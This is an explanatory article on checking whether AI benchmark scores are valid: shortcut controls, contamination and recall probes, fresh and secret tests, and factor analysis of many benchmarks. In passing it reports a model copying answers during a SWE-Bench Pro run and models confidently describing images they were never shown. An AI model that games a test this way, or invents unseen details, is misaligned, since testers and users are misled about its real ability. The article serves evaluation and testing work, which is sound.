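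A low score without the image can also mislead. In a 2025 study, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image on 175 questions that clinicians agreed required it. The model usually refused to answer, so the score is weak evidence of whether it could have used a shortcut. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A tester who uses only that prompt may wrongly conclude that the test has few cues.

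### Why repaired tests can overcorrect

One fix is to delete every question that models answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three models at once, which removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the 240 remaining questions of MicroVQA, a test of microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, down from 61.5% on the full test.

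With five options, guessing would score 20%. The deletion removes questions where the text suggests the right answer, including those guessed correctly by luck, but keeps those where the text suggests a wrong one. It may also keep questions with faulty answer keys. The new score therefore understates how well the model reads images. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned set only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

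*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a 1,000-question set on which accuracy from the text alone is 5.21%. That is also far below what guessing would normally give, so it doesn't show that the text is neutral. A better target is a score close to chance when the image is withheld.

### Changing one decisive detail

A tester can make the test Levesque and colleagues proposed stricter by using both twin sentences instead of one and giving credit only if the system gets both right. This catches a system that ignores the detail that should change its answer.

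Elazar and colleagues' model got 89.7% of single sentences from the Winograd schemas right, but it got both sentences right in 79.4% of pairs. Those percentages match 244 of 272 sentences and 108 of 136 pairs. The model must have got exactly one sentence right in each of the other 28 pairs, so it chose the same noun both times. Its 28 correct answers in those pairs are not evidence that it understood the sentences.

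A system that only guesses will score lower on pairs than on single items, because its chance of guessing correctly is 25% for a pair rather than 50% for one item. The changed version may also be harder or less natural than the original. Levesque and colleagues gave up on some schemas because they couldn't find a second word that made the other answer obvious. Before attributing a lower score to a shortcut, a tester should check that people find both versions equally easy.

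The method also works with images. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) pairs each medical image with a correct caption and a copy in which a random medical term replaces the original one. A model that relies on what captions usually contain can't reliably pick the correct one unless the replacement makes the other implausible. A tester can change the image instead. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model trained without images scored 56% on pathology questions with the correct images and 65% with images from other questions. With only 100 questions, the nine-point difference could be chance, but the model clearly wasn't gaining much from the correct images.

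### Rewording the question

If a system depends on a particular phrase, rewording the test without changing its meaning should lower the system's score. The same control can expose memorised answers. For *WinoWhat* (2025), Gevers, De Marez and colleagues reworded WinoGrande's 1,267 validation sentences, except for 82 they rejected as faulty. All the models they tried scored lower on the reworded sentences. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%, and Gemma 2 27B from 66% to 56%.

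The drop alone doesn't show that the models depended on the original wording, because the position of the blank and the scoring method also changed. Gevers and colleagues moved the blank to the end of every sentence. For the original sentences, they filled the blank with each option and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words that followed. In the new sentences nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, which can be affected by how common each word is.

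Poor rewording could also lower scores. Five language models produced candidate sentences, people chose the best, and 433 needed further editing. All three reviewers accepted 85 of a sample of 100. If the other 15 were awkward or unclear, sentences like them could account for part of a drop of around ten points. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would reword the sentences while leaving the blank in place and the scoring unchanged, and have people answer both versions.

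### Adding irrelevant material

Another possible shortcut is to use everything in the question, on the assumption that test writers include only what matters. Suppose the answer to GSM8K's clips problem is 72, and a tester adds a sentence saying that the girl's brother sold 12 pencils in April. A system that now answers 84 probably added the pencils just because the question mentioned them.

The added sentence has to be clearly irrelevant. If it reads "six of the clips were broken", some people would subtract six, and a system that does the same has interpreted the question differently and hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. The added sentence also makes the question longer, and the length alone may make a system do worse. The tester can check for this by adding the same amount of text without numbers.

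This control also makes the test more realistic for the contract firm, because its contracts contain payment terms, delivery times and warranty periods, all in days. The firm needs to know if irrelevant numbers cause errors in the product's output, whatever the reason.

### Taking away the right option

In a multiple-choice test, a system may choose the correct option only because it usually goes with certain words in the question. Testers can check for this by replacing the correct option with "none of the above". A system that can work out the answer should then choose the new option.

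In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical exams, and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new answer was correct for 68 of them. All six models did worse on the changed versions of those 68. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops and were the two models in the study built to reason at length before answering.

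Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" slightly changes the task. In the original question, a model can choose the best of several imperfect options, but in the new version it has to decide that none of the remaining options is good enough. It may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely right in exams. A model that truly reasons might therefore still do worse on the new version, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should be unaffected because the clinical reasoning is the same. To separate reluctance to choose "none of the above" from lack of medical knowledge, a tester can include questions where that option is wrong, and compare how often the model chooses it when it is right and when it is wrong.

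Newer models still have trouble with missing answers, although the evidence is less direct. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the same replacement in 2,382 items from four datasets. They report that most models they tested had difficulty recognising that the correct answer was missing. They had every model answer without reasoning first, so their result may not apply to models that reason before answering.

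Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, added "none of the above" to the options in 70 diagnostic cases. That option was correct in 18 cases, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of them (22%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 45%. The other options were diagnoses that AI systems had proposed in an earlier study, so the 18 cases are those where none of the proposals was right, and they are probably harder than the rest. Bedi and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same questions in both versions.

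A tester can also remove all the answer options. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models averaged 82.3% on 2,576 medical questions with options and 50.9% without them. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a similar effect in seven models. On one set of skin cases, their average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%.

Guessing explains only part of the drop. With four options, a score of 82.3% corresponds to knowing 76.4% of the answers and guessing the rest, so losing the chance to guess would account for about six of the 31 points. Some questions may make little sense without their options, and a grader may reject a correct diagnosis given under another name. Models can also use the options to rule out alternatives, which is a real skill. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the job. A system that assigns one of ten billing codes will always have a list to choose from, but a doctor who describes a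 patient and asks for a diagnosis won't provide one.

### When the format causes the failure

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a system lacks an ability when the test's format prevented it from showing one. GLUE, for example, included the Winograd schemas as true/false questions. Given the sentence about councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, the system had to decide whether it followed that the demonstrators feared violence. In 2018, systems built on the language model BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. In 2019, Kocijan and others changed the questions back into a choice between two nouns, and their system scored 74.7%. They had also trained it on additional pronoun problems, so the improvement may not be due to the format alone.

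A published disagreement about the schemas partly concerns the same issue. To find out what language models had learned before any training on such problems, Elazar and colleagues rewrote the trophy sentence to end "because the trophy is too …" and had the models choose between "large" and "small". When a model had to get both twins right, it did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on tens of thousands of similar problems.

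Kocijan and colleagues replied that this analysis focused on systems trained for the task and did not cover newer ones that learned only from general text. One of the newer systems, GPT-3, scored 88.3% on the schemas and 77.7% on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande score was close to the 79.1% scored by the best model that Sakaguchi and colleagues had trained on that test. Elazar and colleagues had already urged caution about GPT-3 because its training text included some of the schemas. Even so, its WinoGrande score makes it hard to argue that a language model needs training on thousands of such problems to do well. The chance-level results may reflect the limits of the older models, the new format or both.

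Format still affects current models. Du and colleagues split multiple-choice medical questions into a separate question for each option, such as "Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?" Kimi-K2.6 gained 5.4 points and Baichuan-M3, a medical model, lost 6.2. Baichuan-M3 had been ahead by 56.3% to 54.2%, so the change put it more than nine points behind. Changing the order of the options had little effect on average scores, where gains and losses can cancel out, but it changed 10.3% of Qwen3.8-27B's individual answers.

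Length limits can cause failures that look like wrong answers. When Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 without images at its highest reasoning setting, it sometimes reached the maximum output length, so they used a lower setting. Counting those runs as errors would have made the model seem less able to answer from the text alone.

A tester should count refusals, cut-off responses and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers. Suppose a system gets 350 of 500 items right and the length limit cuts off its responses to another 60. Its score is 70%, but it could have scored up to 82% without the limit. Rerunning those 60 items with a higher limit would show how many it can get right. If the product will have the same limit, however, the buyer should rely on the 70%.

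### Shortcuts and fitness for a use

Some shortcuts work as well in the job as in the test. If all of the firm's suppliers used one template, with the notice period always in clause 14, a product that copied the number from clause 14 would make few mistakes. It would start to fail when a supplier sent a different template, and the firm could not have predicted this from the old test score. For each shortcut it finds, the firm has to ask whether the cue it relies on will still be there in next year's contracts.

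In medicine, information outside the image can be useful, since doctors also consider a patient's age and symptoms. The danger is that a system may give no sign that it lacks the image. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about 200 images without supplying them, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. A hospital where uploads sometimes fail needs to test directly how the system responds when an image is missing, even if the system does very well on an image test with all textual cues removed.

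If a system keeps its score under well-designed controls, the buyer has better evidence that it has the ability being tested. But the controls don't cover tasks that the test leaves out. The contract vendor's system could pass every control and still fail to find the right clause in a long document.

Removing shortcuts also doesn't guarantee that the remaining questions measure anything useful. *NeuroQA* (2026) built a test on brain scans, balancing the answers and removing questions with predictable wording. The test was harder to answer without the images than the other public medical image tests it was compared with. The best score without images was 49.4%, where chance was 39.5%. Clinicians who could see the scans averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. A hospital would need to know why clinicians did so poorly before using a high score on this test to choose a system for reading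 scans.

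## Testing whether the system remembered the answers

Contamination can still inflate the score of a system that passes every control for shortcuts. The contract vendor's questions, for example, come from published contracts, so its model could have learned some of the answers from the web. How this affects a claim depends on what the training data contained.

| Training data contained | Example | Effect on a claim about new contracts |
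|---|---|---|
| The item itself | The system can complete a test question and its answer from the first few words. | Score too high |
| The solution in another form | A web page lists the notice period of the contract in the question. | Score too high |
| Similar items | The system practised on thousands of other notice clauses. | Fair for similar clauses, too high for "legal reasoning" |

Recall is harmless if the system will be used only on cases it has already seen. If the firm bought everything on a trade association's standard terms, a system that had memorised those terms would give the right notice periods until the association changed them. The system cannot recall the terms of a new contract. An amended contract is riskier still, because the system may give the 60 days it memorised when the contract now requires 90.

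Both useful and useless knowledge can raise a model's score on the same test. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only twelve popular Python projects, and the research group Epoch AI questions whether its results carry over to companies' private code. A developer who works on one of the twelve, the web framework Django, benefits if a model knows Django's files and conventions, but gains nothing if it remembers how an old Django bug was fixed, because nobody has to fix that bug again.

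### Searching the training data

A developer can search the training data for test items. *IronLLM* (2026) describes two such searches for a small language model. The developers looked for training documents that shared many five-word sequences with benchmark questions, giving rare sequences more weight. They also searched data from a later training stage for passages with the same meaning. After they removed the matching items, most of the model's scores barely changed.

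Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for the test questions, because few companies release that data. Word matching also misses translations and paraphrases of the questions. Removing the original file from the training data isn't enough, because copies of a new benchmark quickly spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026).

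Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show how much its presence there raised the score. A tester might compare scores on items found in the training data with scores on the rest, but the two groups can differ in other ways. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two programming tests that found score gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Problems that appear often on the web may also be easier, so memory may explain only part of those gaps.

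In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) avoided this difficulty by controlling which answers each model saw. Singh invented 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, and nothing in a task revealed which option was right. For each type of task, Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and repeated every answer 64 times. The copies got about 25% right on tasks whose answers they had not seen, the same as guessing, and between 28% and 36% on the others, depending on the model and the type of task. Because the gain from exposure varied from 3.2 to 10.7 points, there is no standard correction to subtract from a contaminated score.

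### OpenAI's recall probes

An outsider can ask a model to reproduce an item from memory. OpenAI did this for every task in SWE-bench Verified as part of its February 2026 audit. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, tests and original fix. Over 15 turns, it could vary its questions, the tested model's general instructions and the opening words of that model's reply.

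After each turn, another model judged how much the reply revealed about the task that GPT-5 had not supplied. If the judge rated the evidence as strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published, which include one from each model:

| Model | Information it received | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | The task's code and part of the description of a Django login problem | The exact condition that the fix added, including a check on the password that the hint didn't mention |
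| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task's code and the topic of a problem in Astropy, an astronomy library | The file, the function, a comment word for word and the four lines of code below it that the fix removed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's code | Details of the description and the fix, including a new text-matching pattern and the line numbers |

A model is very unlikely to guess a programmer's comment word for word, so these examples are strong evidence of exposure. They are weaker evidence that exposure raised the scores, because OpenAI doesn't report the share of tasks for which it found strong recall, and a model that can recite a fix after many rounds of questioning may not use it when working on the task. A model that fails to recite a fix may still have learned part of it.

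One task does suggest that outside knowledge helped a model pass. The hidden tests for a change to Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and it solved the task, one of the 31 that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. OpenAI attributes the knowledge to Django's release notes, so the model could have solved the task without having memorised it. A developer writing the next version of Django can't rely on that kind of help, because the release notes for that version don't exist yet.

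A test for recall needs a comparison, because a model can sometimes work out an answer that it seems to have remembered. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal task descriptions to models piece by piece. Every model showed signs of recall in more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests in more than 18%. But they counted naming the right file as a sign of recall, and a model that knows a project well may infer the file from the bug report.

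Two earlier studies compared SWE-bench Verified with other sources of bugs. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models named the faulty file from the bug report alone in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in no more than 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025), two Claude models did three times better on SWE-bench Verified than on two other sets of tasks from popular Python projects. The models may have done better because they remembered the answers, but the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified may also contain more clues.

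Researchers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to text can also use them to check whether it saw the test in training, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen. However, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that later training on human feedback can erase this signal. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a current model did not see the test.

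OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. That was a reason to prefer Pro before the second audit found so many broken tasks. A recall probe can't catch a system that copies the answer during the test, as one model did on SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. To catch such copying, a tester has to read the system's logs.

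### Changing names and numbers

A tester can also change the items so that a memorised answer no longer fits. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the falls, and hypothesised that the models could not reason logically.

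The evidence for a general fall is weaker than it first looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, accounting for the shared difficulty of all 50 versions of a problem, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When the researchers allowed for this, about half of the eight changes were no longer significant.

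What researchers can detect by changing a test's questions depends on what the system remembers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the mathematics test MATH. Scores rose steeply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than models that had never seen the test, because they had memorised the text and could solve few problems without it.

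Singh's models still showed gains of 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded, because the fact they had learned was still correct in the new wording. Similarly, a system that has learned a supplier's notice period from a web page will still answer correctly if a tester rewords the question. Changing the notice period in the contract would expose this, because the remembered answer would then be wrong. Neither rewording the question nor changing the contract would reveal that the system had been trained on similar items.

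#### Renaming the code in SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 2026 models. They reworded the bug reports, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the program did. For example, they renamed `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` wherever the model would see it.

| Model | Original tasks | Renaming only | All four changes |
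|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not reported | 42.3% |

The Gemini model was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its larger fall isn't comparable with the other models' falls. Rewording only the bug reports had almost no effect on the results of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested that way.

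An unfamiliar name can also make code harder for anyone to follow. To check whether the changes had just made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of steps the model took is better evidence. The changes increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks, which suggests that the model had relied on familiar names to navigate the older projects.

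For a company with private code, the lower scores are probably the better guide, because its file and function names will also be unfamiliar to the system. A company that works on Django has less reason to discount the original scores, because its developers will use the familiar names, but remembered fixes may still have inflated those scores.

### Writing a fresh parallel test

A fresh parallel test has new items of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built one for GSM8K, called GSM1k, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the problems without help from language models, following examples with a specified number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. Of 2,108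 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

They then checked that the two tests matched. People asked to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four GSM8K problems succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

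Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that contamination explains all the drops in score. One model had a large drop although it assigned a fairly low probability to the GSM8K text, which suggests it had not memorised the problems. They think developers may also have trained on similar data, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Conversely, the Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training and showed minimal drops. A fresh test can measure the gap between old and new items but can't identify its cause.

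### Comparing old and new items

Writing a parallel test is expensive, so a tester can instead compare a model's scores on existing items from before and after the date when its training data ends. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a study in which GPT-4 did much worse on medium and hard competition problems that appeared after that date than on earlier ones. The tester needs to know the cutoff date for every stage of training, because developers may add newer data after the main stage.

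Newer items may also be harder. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks, a difference of almost 30 points. The two sets cover different projects and bugs, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to memory.

Comparison systems that cannot have seen either set can help to separate difficulty from exposure. Suppose that a system scores 85% on old items and 70% on fresh ones, while the comparison systems fall from 60% to 55%. The comparison suggests that the fresh items are harder by 5 points. The remaining fall is

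(85 − 70) − (60 − 55) = 10 points

About 10 points of the system's score on the old items are then attributable to exposure, and without it the system would have scored about 75%. This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The tested system has not seen the fresh items.
- The extra difficulty costs every system the same number of points.
- Each system took both sets under the same conditions, with the same tools and scoring rule.

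The second assumption is the most doubtful, because the harder items may lower a strong system's score by more or fewer points than a weak one's. If they instead reduce every system's score by the same proportion, the tested system would have scored 70 × 60/55 = 76.4% on the old items without exposure, and the effect of exposure would be 8.6 points.

Chance affects this estimate more. With 500 independent items in each set and one comparison system, the 95% interval around the 10 points runs from about 2 to 18. It would be narrower if the two systems tended to fail the same items. The calculation also counts practice on similar items as "exposure" if that practice helped more with the old items than with the fresh ones.

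Good comparison systems are hard to find because systems older than the test are usually much weaker than current ones. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which showed little difference between GSM8K and GSM1k, but models of that generation solved so few word problems that a difference could hardly have appeared. Zhang and colleagues also compared how well people do on the two sets, which may be more informative.

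A buyer with new cases may not need the calculation. If the new cases resemble the buyer's work, the 70% is the relevant score, whatever caused the fall from 85%. But the buyer shouldn't subtract the same 10 points from a competing system's score on the old items, because that system may have had more or less exposure to them.

### Keeping the test secret

If nobody publishes the items, developers can't collect them from the web by accident. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, publishes only scores and a few example items. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because testing a company's model over the internet requires sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but they kept some problems in reserve in case GSM1k leaked. Secrecy also can't prevent developers from training on similar items.

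The main drawback of a secret test is that outsiders can't check its questions or answers. Independent researchers found many of the faults in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the items. A secret test could have just as many wrong answer keys and overly strict checks, and readers of its scores would have no way to find out. They also couldn't judge whether its items resemble their own work.

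The problem is worse if the company that keeps the test secret also sells the system. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and the previous model 68.5%. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and did not describe what the test contains or how anyone checked it. A buyer can't tell whether the new model scored 4.6 points higher because it programs better or because the test happens to suit it.

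Testers can reduce these drawbacks. An independent reviewer could inspect a random sample of the items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. The tester could also release the whole test once it is no longer needed. Zhang and colleagues promised that they would publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it. Later release lets others check the results, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to decide now.

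The contract firm is in a better position because it can use its own contracts as a secret test. If they have never been public, no model is likely to have learned their notice periods, and the firm's lawyers can check every answer. Before running the test, the firm should make sure that the vendor's terms forbid training on uploaded contracts. Otherwise, the next version of the product may have memorized them, and the firm will need different contracts to test it.

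## Comparing the score with scores on other tests

A test can have sound reference answers, few shortcuts and no leaked items, and still not measure the ability it is named for. Suppose the contract vendor's 500 clause questions pass every check so far, and the vendor calls the result a score for legal reasoning. If the questions do measure legal reasoning, models that do well on them should also do well on other tests of legal reasoning (convergent evidence). Scores on the clause questions should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant evidence). Checking this requires scores from many models on many tests.

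### Two abilities in two formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call every test a "trait-method unit" because its scores depend partly on the ability and partly on how it is measured. Scores on two multiple-choice tests may agree because the tests measure the same ability, or because some systems are good at multiple choice. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs to measure at least two abilities using at least two formats.

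Here is an invented example. A tester runs 50 models on four law tests and calculates the correlation between each pair:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.92) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.94) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | 0.40 | (0.88) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.52 | (0.90) |

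The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself. Campbell and Fiske have four requirements for the rest:

1. Tests of the same ability in different formats (0.70 and 0.72) should correlate well above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither ability nor format (0.40 and 0.38).
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different abilities in the same format (0.55 and 0.52).
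4. The abilities should be related in the same pattern whatever the format. This only becomes a real check with three or more abilities, because two abilities have just one relationship.

The invented tests meet the first three. Format still matters, because the reasoning and knowledge tests correlate at 0.55 and 0.52 when they share a format and at about 0.39 when they don't. If the correlations of 0.70 and 0.72 had been 0.45, format would have mattered more than ability. If all six correlations had been about 0.8, the two reasoning tests would have correlated strongly with each other, but the tester would have had no evidence that they measure anything different from the knowledge tests.

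A test can fail validation by correlating too highly with tests meant to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of its parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of a test of general mental alertness. The study therefore gave no support to social intelligence as a separate ability. A shared format can also raise correlations between measures of different traits. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

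### Fifty-six AI tests compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks are presented as tests of capabilities such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 as tests of aspects of safety such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped tests that are presented as measuring similar things, because nobody had designed the set to test each ability in each format. They then compared how the tests rank the models, within groups and between them.

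They first dropped eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best model from the middle one. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models had followed the output format. In one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

On the remaining 48, capability tests with the same label agreed much better than safety tests with the same label, with an average rank correlation 0.29 higher. For tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content, the correlations were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the safety tests are bad, because a label such as "bias" may cover several things that need not be correlated. For a buyer, the low correlations mean that a good result on one bias test is weak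 evidence about the result on another.

The capability tests had the opposite problem, because tests with the same label correlated, on average, no more strongly than tests with different labels (a difference of 0.00). This average excludes summarisation, which was distinct from the others. For example, tests labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" ranked models in much the same order.

#### One trait or two

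Two tests can rank models alike for different reasons, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual responses, for the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct response depends on the system's trait θ and the item's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

For each pair of tests, one version of the model gives each system a single θ for both tests, and the other gives it a separate θ for each. The researchers hid 20% of the responses and measured how well each version predicted them, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If the second θ barely raises AUC, one trait describes both tests about as well as two.

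| Pair of tests | Average gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One knowledge test and one reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

By this measure, two reasoning tests have slightly less in common with each other than a reasoning test has with a knowledge test.

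Models that do well on refusal tests tend to do badly on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model turns down harmless requests. The average correlation is −0.42. Desai and colleagues treat this as a case where two labels refer to different traits. But they note elsewhere in the paper that a statistical model with one trait can't represent two tests that move in opposite directions, so a single tendency to refuse everything could also produce the 0.062 in the last row. The two kinds of test are still worth running together, since a system that refuses every request would get a perfect score on the refusal tests.

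#### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues then asked whether tests agree because they share a label or because they share a format. They compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests in three formats: multiple choice, free response marked by exact match, and free response marked by a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the formats into only two, tests marked by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for label fell to −0.058.

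These coefficients are probably weaker evidence against the labels than they appear. In this comparison, every test with an AI grader is a refusal test, and only one refusal test uses multiple choice, so the data can't separate the effects of format and label well. The multiple-choice refusal test may also differ from the other refusal tests in more than format, because choosing "Option A" in a question about safety is a different behaviour from turning down a harmful request.

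The comparison among bias tests is easier to interpret. If these tests measure gender bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72.

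#### A bias test that follows reasoning

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. A typical item mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model that picks the man may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just be bad at recognizing when a passage doesn't contain the answer.

An earlier factor analysis had linked the bias benchmark BBQ to reasoning, so Desai and colleagues had a reason to check it before they saw their own results. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They list BBQ accuracy as the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new model could score higher than the last because it reasons better, even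 if its bias hasn't changed. BBQ also produces a bias score, and a buyer who cares about bias should ask for it.

The method can also support a test's label. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any group of capability tests. When Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024, eight of the nine main results held for both the older and the newer models. The ninth pointed the same way, but there were too few models to be sure.

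### Looking for common factors

Dozens of tests produce too many correlations to take in by eye. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities that would account for them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that the method treats tests as survey questions and models as respondents, an analogy that is mathematical rather than cognitive.

With one factor, a model's score on test i (rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1) is

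xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

Here f is the model's value on the factor, λᵢ is the loading (how strongly the test depends on the factor), and eᵢ is the part specific to that test, including its errors. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor would explain all the variance that the tests share, but only 65% of their total variance (the average of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49), so percentages from different studies are comparable only if they all refer to shared variance or all refer to total variance.

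The calculation gives the same result whatever f is, whether an ability, the number of parameters or the size of the developer's budget.

#### What model size explains

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, tries to separate a model's ability from its size. It uses the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. That factor had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks, and a curve based on the number of parameters explained 47% of its variation. Kearns concludes that this general factor is illusory and is a proxy for model size.

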